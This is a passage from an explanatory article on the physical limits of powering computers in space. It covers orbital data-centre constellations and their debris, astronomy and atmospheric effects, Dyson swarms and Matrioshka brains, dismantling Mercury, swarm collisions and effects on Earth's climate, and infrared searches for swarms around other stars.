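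By Turyshev's ratios, each AI1 would have nearly 1,000 square metres of panels and radiators, so the constellation would have nearly 1,000 square kilometres, more than the area of Berlin. If the million fragments were spread evenly between altitudes of 200 and 2,000 kilometres, each satellite would be hit about once every eight years, and the constellation more than 100,000 times a year. This estimate is rough because debris is much denser at some altitudes than at others. Most hits would only punch a hole in a panel, but some would disable satellites or break off new fragments.

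### Telescopes and the upper atmosphere

Satellites reflect sunlight, and those in dawn-dusk orbits are in sunlight nearly all the time. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (2026) simulated a large constellation's effect on a new survey telescope in Chile. In some colour filters, the satellites made the twilight sky more than ten times brighter than its natural level, and the effect faded only slowly towards midnight. Even under a full Moon, the background more than doubled in several filters. Astronomers can remove a satellite's streak from an image, but a brighter background hides faint objects across the whole image.

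People might also notice the satellites without a telescope. *Rings in the Sky* (2026) modelled three designs based on companies' filings and found that satellites could outnumber visible stars at certain times of night unless they are made dimmer or their number is limited. They would form bright arcs if they kept to similar orbital planes, and would otherwise spread across the whole sky.

The outcome depends heavily on each satellite's brightness. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026) assumes that SpaceX's satellites would have magnitude 7 at a distance of 550 kilometres, just too faint for the naked eye. Because the satellites need such large panels and radiators, it also tests magnitude 5, which is visible to the naked eye and more than six times as bright. Half the satellites modelled fly in orbits that keep them above the horizon only during twilight, which would protect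 observations in the darkest hours but not searches for asteroids near the Sun.

Launches and re-entries would also pollute the upper atmosphere. A Starship flight burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane. The 8,000 to 14,000 flights a year needed to maintain the constellation would emit about 25 to 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than a tenth of what gas plants would emit to supply 120 gigawatts.

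Soot is a greater concern because rockets release it in the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, so it can absorb sunlight for years. Methane engines probably make less soot than the kerosene engines on older rockets, but few measurements exist, and the amount matters a great deal at dozens of flights a day.

Satellites that burn up on re-entry leave metal particles, including aluminium oxide, which may speed up ozone destruction. Replacing 200,000 satellites a year would bring down 0.8 to 1.4 million tonnes, at least 40 times the mass of natural meteoroids that reach the atmosphere each year. Scientists do not yet know what effect this would have. SpaceX has asked to leave some dead satellites in higher orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun, which would avoid part of this pollution. Using higher orbits would leave more objects in space for centuries, and sending satellites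 into orbit around the Sun would take a lot of propellant. The FCC has postponed its decision on the request.

### How much power could low orbits hold?

Researchers usually measure the capacity of low orbits in satellites, not in watts. *Averting `Gravity'* describes one group of models, MIT's Orbital Capacity Assessment Tool, used to find populations of satellites and debris that stay stable over time. The power such a population could supply depends on the size of each satellite. Supplying a terawatt would take a million one-megawatt satellites, or more than eight million AI1s. Fewer, larger satellites would be easier to steer around each other, but their total area would stay about the same, and so would the number of hits from small debris.

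Sunlight sets a much higher limit. The dawn-dusk plane roughly faces the Sun, and between altitudes of 500 and 1,002 kilometres it forms a ring with an area of 22 million square kilometres. Panels filling this ring could supply about 4,000 terawatts to computers by Turyshev's ratios. SpaceX's million satellites would fill about 0.003% of the ring, so traffic would become a problem long before sunlight ran short.

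Heat would also limit computing in low orbit before the ring was full. Each watt of computing there sends about 1.7 watts of extra heat to the Earth, so about 380 terawatts would eventually warm the planet by one degree. Solar panels in bright deserts could power more computing than that for the same warming. To avoid this limit, the computers would have to be much farther from the Earth.

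## Computers around the whole Sun: Dyson swarms

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some three billion times what the Earth absorbs. A Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun, could run computers on much of this power and radiate the heat straight to space. Even a millionth of the Sun's light, converted at 20% efficiency, would supply 77 million TW of electricity, over 100,000 times what desert solar panels could provide if they warmed the Earth by one degree. At 9 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt, such a swarm would weigh about as much as an asteroid 80 to 130 kilometres across. A swarm of this size would barely affect the Earth, so the main obstacle is building an industry in space that can process that much rock. Collisions and effects on the Earth become serious once a swarm collects around 1% of the Sun's light.

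### What Dyson proposed

Dyson swarms are named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was looking for a way to detect aliens. In his one-page 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, he argued that a civilisation whose industry grew by 1% a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years and would then need most of its star's light. However it used that energy, it would have to release the same amount as heat, so Dyson proposed that astronomers look for dark objects that glow in the infrared at 200 to 300 K.

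To show that the idea was not absurd, Dyson calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer 2 to 3 metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Dyson imagined people living on this layer and did not mention computers. He wrote that he was not predicting that humans would build such a layer.

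Dyson soon clarified that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, not the solid shell many readers had pictured, which he called "mechanically impossible" (Wright 2020, *Dyson Spheres*). A solid shell would buckle. It would also drift, because the gravitational pull between the Sun and the different parts of a uniform shell cancels out. Nothing would keep the shell centred, and a small push could eventually bring it into contact with the Sun. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found an exception for a rigid shell around the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other. For the Sun and Jupiter, that shell would surround Jupiter, so it would not help collect sunlight.

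### From habitats to computers

In the 1990s, writers on future technology began to consider what a computer could do with a star's whole energy output. Anders Sandberg's 1999 study *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* reviewed the physical limits on such machines. It covered density, speed, size, heat and communication, according to the abstract in Hanson's *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (1999). Vice reports that Sandberg thought civilisations would probably use Dyson spheres to power star-sized computers.

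One of Sandberg's designs is a single, nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material, 9,000 kilometres in size, surrounded by fusion reactors. Only the outermost 1.35 kilometres contain processors and memory. Optical links fill the rest, more than 99.9% of the volume, even though Sandberg assumed that only 1% of connections cover long distances.

Heat is an even greater problem for a solid computer. If each cubic metre produces P watts and the heat leaves only from the surface, the largest possible radius is

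R = 3σT⁴/P

In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg applied this to a ball that produces as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain. At 3,600 K, about the highest temperature at which any ordinary material stays solid, the ball could have a radius of 2 kilometres. At 300 K the radius could be about 10 centimetres, roughly the size of a human head. Pumped coolant and separate radiators allow larger machines, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the connections. Sandberg concluded that a planet-sized computer would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of storage.

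In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), Robert Bradbury argued that an object the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and would waste much of its energy pumping coolant. Bradbury preferred to spread the machine out in layers around the star, as a "Matrioshka brain", named after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost layer of computers orbits close to the star and runs hot. Each layer farther out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, and the outermost and coldest layer radiates to space at only slightly above the temperature of the cosmic background, about 3 K. In *Re* (1999), Bradbury described the paper that set out this design as more a collection of notes than a formal presentation.

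The computers would have to stay in space with the collectors. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* describes swarms that send their power to planets by laser or microwave beam, but any power beamed to the Earth would become heat there and count toward the same limit as heat from a reactor. Sending back only the results of calculations avoids this.

### Why a colder computer needs so much more radiator

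The Landauer limit falls in proportion to temperature, so an ideal computer at 100 K can erase three times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. But a surface at 100 K sheds only 1/81 as much heat per square metre. For a complete swarm that radiates outwards, the radius R follows from

L = 4πR²σT⁴

where L is the Sun's output. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates how many bits such a swarm could erase per second:

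bits per second = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T_Sun)

The last factor is the limit on converting heat to work that also applies to a power station, with the Sun's surface as the hot side. The factor of 4/3 arises because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat conducted at temperature T.

The next table applies both equations, with the Sun's surface at 5,772 K. It assumes that collectors, computers and radiators together weigh one kilogram per square metre, which is very light. One astronomical unit (AU) is the Earth's distance from the Sun.

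| Temperature | Radius | Area | Mass | Time for light to cross | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 6.8 × 10²¹ m² | 2% of Mercury | 2.6 minutes | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 8.3 × 10²³ m² | 2.5 Mercuries | 29 minutes | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 6.8 × 10²⁵ m² | 11 Earths | 4.3 hours | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 8.3 × 10²⁷ m² | 1,400 Earths | 2 days | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ |

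Cooling the swarm from 300 K to 100 K multiplies its area and mass by 81 but its total computing by only 3.1, so each kilogram does 26 times less computing. The swarm also becomes nine times as wide, so a signal takes over four hours to cross it. This delay rules out any calculation that requires distant parts of the swarm to exchange results often. A swarm at 30 K would need about three times the mass of all the planets combined.

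Wright therefore expects builders to prefer small, hot swarms. Once a swarm catches all the light, doubling its mass and moving it outwards increases its computing by only about 19%. If builders have too little material to catch most of the light, they should put it as close to the star as the machines can survive, because the stronger sunlight outweighs the loss of efficiency. Collectors on random orbits also shade each other. They catch 63% of the light if their total area equals that of a full sphere around the star, and 95% with three times that area.

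Swarms of conventional silicon would run about as hot as their chips allow, because silicon uses so much more energy than the Landauer limit that cooling gains little. If a swarm turned 20% of the Sun's output into electricity, chips at their estimated efficiency bound would perform about 3.6 × 10⁴¹ FP4 operations per second. That is about 100 billion times what the same chips could do on Earth with enough desert solar power to cause one degree of warming.

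### Do nested shells help?

At the Landauer limit, Bradbury's nesting gains nothing. Suppose an inner shell radiates at temperature T₁ and an outer shell at a lower temperature T₂. Leaving out the constants that both share, Wright's formula gives

inner shell: 1/T₁ − 1/T_Sun

outer shell: 1/T₂ − 1/T₁

The T₁ terms cancel when the two are added, so the total equals what the outer shell could do alone. An inner shell only moves some of the computing closer to the star. Wright finds that an inner shell reduces the total if the machines that extract energy have practical losses.

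Nesting shells can help if the computers use a fixed amount of energy per operation, far above the Landauer limit, as present chips do. For such computers, the amount of energy matters more than the temperature at which the heat leaves, and each shell can reuse most of the energy from the one inside it. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. The total can exceed the star's output because each shell turns the energy into heat and passes it on to a colder one.

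The outer layers are a very poor use of material, though. At one kilogram per square metre, the 10 K shell would have a third of the Sun's mass. By contrast, adding a 1,000 K shell inside a 300 K one increases the total area by less than 1% and the usable energy by about 60%. But the computers in it would have to work at 1,000 K, where silicon chips fail. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury anticipated this and proposed making each layer from materials suited to its temperature, including titanium carbide, aluminium oxide and diamond. The case for a Matrioshka brain thus depends on whether anyone can build computers that work well when red-hot but are far less efficient than physics allows, because the extra shells would be pointless if the computers approached the Landauer limit.

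### Taking Mercury apart

A complete swarm needs a planet's worth of material. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes how builders could start small and use the energy from the first collectors to make more. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out a timetable for this in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which is mainly about sending probes to other galaxies. They chose Mercury as the source of material because it is close to the Sun, rich in metal and easier to escape from than the Earth.

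They start with one square kilometre of solar collectors and assume that

- collectors turn a third of sunlight into usable energy,
- a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet,
- half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, and
- turning material into working collectors in orbit takes five years.

On these assumptions, robots would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

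Sunlight at Mercury averages 9,100 watts per square metre, so each square metre of collector provides about 300 watts for lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 million joules. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Each square metre of collector could therefore lift enough material for about 135 more square metres a year, or nearly 700 in five years. At that rate, one square kilometre of collector would grow into a complete swarm in six five-year rounds, or 30 years.

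Energy is so plentiful in this scheme that the total time depends mostly on how long each round takes. If processing took 50 years instead of five, the project would take over 200 years. The original timetable amounts to 55 doublings at less than seven months each, about as fast as Binder's best case for an automated economy with present technology. The swarm would take 55 years at one doubling a year and about 120 years at one every 2.2 years. All of these times are counted from when robots can mine, refine and build on Mercury without help, and no one can say when that will be.

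Mercury would overheat on the 31-year schedule. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in less than 80 minutes. Doing it in four years would take 1.4 × 10²² watts, and under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, processing and losses would use another nine times as much. If all of that extra energy became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even launchers that wasted only 10% of their energy would heat the surface to over 4,000 K. At 1,000 K, the surface would take around 1,500 years to radiate away the launchers' losses alone.

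The builders could avoid much of this by refining the material in space and launching it hot. A kilogram of rock at 1,000 K holds about 700,000 joules more heat than at room temperature, roughly the energy a 90% efficient launcher would waste in launching it. That might make a schedule of decades feasible again, but it would require mines and launchers that work in glowing rock.

The finished swarm would also be better suited to generating power than to computing. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance that radiated outwards would settle at about 630 K, which is too hot for silicon chips. Keeping them cool enough would take roughly ten times as much radiating area, so the same material would have to provide each square metre, including the computers, with less than 0.4 kilograms.

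### How a swarm could grind itself to dust

A complete swarm on random orbits would destroy itself almost at once. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long an average collector would go before something hit it:

collision time ≈ orbital period/(2π × share of the sky covered)

For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is 0.16 years, or about two months. But the earliest collisions, at tens of kilometres per second, would start the same chain reaction that threatens satellites in low orbit. Lacki calculates that it would reduce the swarm to fragments in about two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that an untended swarm with randomised orbits would immediately self-destruct.

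Builders could place many collectors one behind another on the same orbit and keep neighbouring orbits from crossing. But collectors must pass over every part of the Sun to catch all its light, which makes it hard to fit in enough orbits that never cross. According to Lacki, planets would also disturb the orbits enough to make them cross within some millions of years, and the pressure of sunlight would disturb them too.

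A working swarm would therefore need constant steering. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) suggests that the collectors could use sunlight to steer by tilting like sails. But in a nearly complete swarm, a collector that lost control would hit another within a couple of months on average, unless its neighbours moved aside or something removed it. With trillions of collectors, some would lose control all the time.

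Sparse swarms are much safer because the collision time grows as coverage falls. The collision time is 16 years at 1% coverage, which leaves time to retrieve failed collectors, and about 160,000 years at one-millionth coverage.

### What a swarm would do to the Earth

If a swarm between the Earth and the Sun radiates its waste heat evenly in all directions, all the energy it takes from sunlight continues outwards as infrared, and the total reaching the Earth stays the same. People often overlook this heat and assume that the swarm would freeze the Earth.

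A complete swarm would still change the Earth drastically. The planet would receive no sunlight, only an average of 340 watts of infrared per square metre. Unlike sunlight, this infrared would mostly heat the upper air, so there would be little greenhouse effect. The ground would probably settle near 278 K (5 °C), the temperature at which an ideal surface emits that much infrared per square metre. The oceans would not all freeze, but the planet would be dark and plants would die.

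A swarm could also send its heat out of the plane in which the planets orbit, so that it affected Earth only by shading it. If the swarm blocked 1% of sunlight, Earth would cool by 0.7 K according to Balbi and Lingam's energy balance, and climate feedbacks would increase the cooling to about 1.8 K.

| Share of sunlight collected | Electricity at 20% efficiency | Collision time without steering | Cooling of the Earth from shade alone, with feedbacks |
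|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 77 million TW | 160,000 years | 0.0002 K |
| One ten-thousandth | 7.7 billion TW | 1,600 years | 0.02 K |
| 1% | 770 billion TW | 16 years | 1.8 K |
| All | 77 trillion TW | 2 months | No sunlight |

A swarm beyond the Earth's orbit would heat the Earth without shading it. The sphere that Dyson described, at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would have a temperature of about 278 K. If it were complete, its inner side would add 340 watts of infrared per square metre to the sunlight the Earth already receives. That is more than a warm, humid atmosphere can radiate to space, so the oceans would evaporate. Covering 1% of the sphere with panels that radiate from both faces would add 1.7 watts per square metre. That would warm the Earth by 0.5 K without feedbacks and 1.3 K with them, or somewhat less if the upper air absorbed most of the infrared.

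Wright describes how optical devices that let radiation travel only one way might reduce the inward glow. Such devices exist for narrow beams of light, but nobody has built any that can handle a star's worth of heat. Colder swarms would also do less harm, but a complete one at 100 K would still add about 6 watts per square metre, enough to warm the Earth by more than 4 K once feedbacks are included.

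Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth is complicated because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit or lies in it. The builders would have to time each collector's crossings or use mirrors to replace the lost light. Either method would give up very little of the Sun's output, but it would have to be designed into the swarm and maintained.

### Searches around other stars

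Astronomers could not properly follow up Dyson's suggestion until 1983, when the satellite IRAS surveyed the sky in the infrared. It found many bright infrared sources, as Dyson had expected, because dust around young and dying stars also absorbs starlight and glows. He had warned that such a glow would not by itself prove that anyone had built anything.

The physicist Richard Carrigan made the most thorough search of these data. According to Centauri Dreams, it covered 250,000 sources across 96% of the sky, looked for temperatures between 100 and 600 K, and could detect complete swarms out to about 1,000 light-years, a region with roughly a million Sun-like stars. *Starry Messages* (2010) reports that sixteen sources remained, all with some feature that cast doubt on them. Wright adds that the four best were probably distant red giants. Another team found no good candidates among 384 nearby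 Sun-like stars, and searches for whole galaxies full of swarms found none either.

In 2024 Project Hephaistos used newer satellite data to pick seven candidates from about five million stars. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them, probably dusty galaxies in the background whose infrared light had mixed with that of the stars.

These results suggest that nearly complete swarms at moderate temperatures are rare or absent among nearby stars. They are weak evidence about whether such swarms are possible, since there may be no civilisations nearby, or none that wanted to build one. Collisions might also have ground abandoned swarms to dust long ago. Carrigan's search would have missed the hot, compact swarms that Wright considers the best use of material, and none of the searches would have detected a swarm that collected only a millionth of its star's light.
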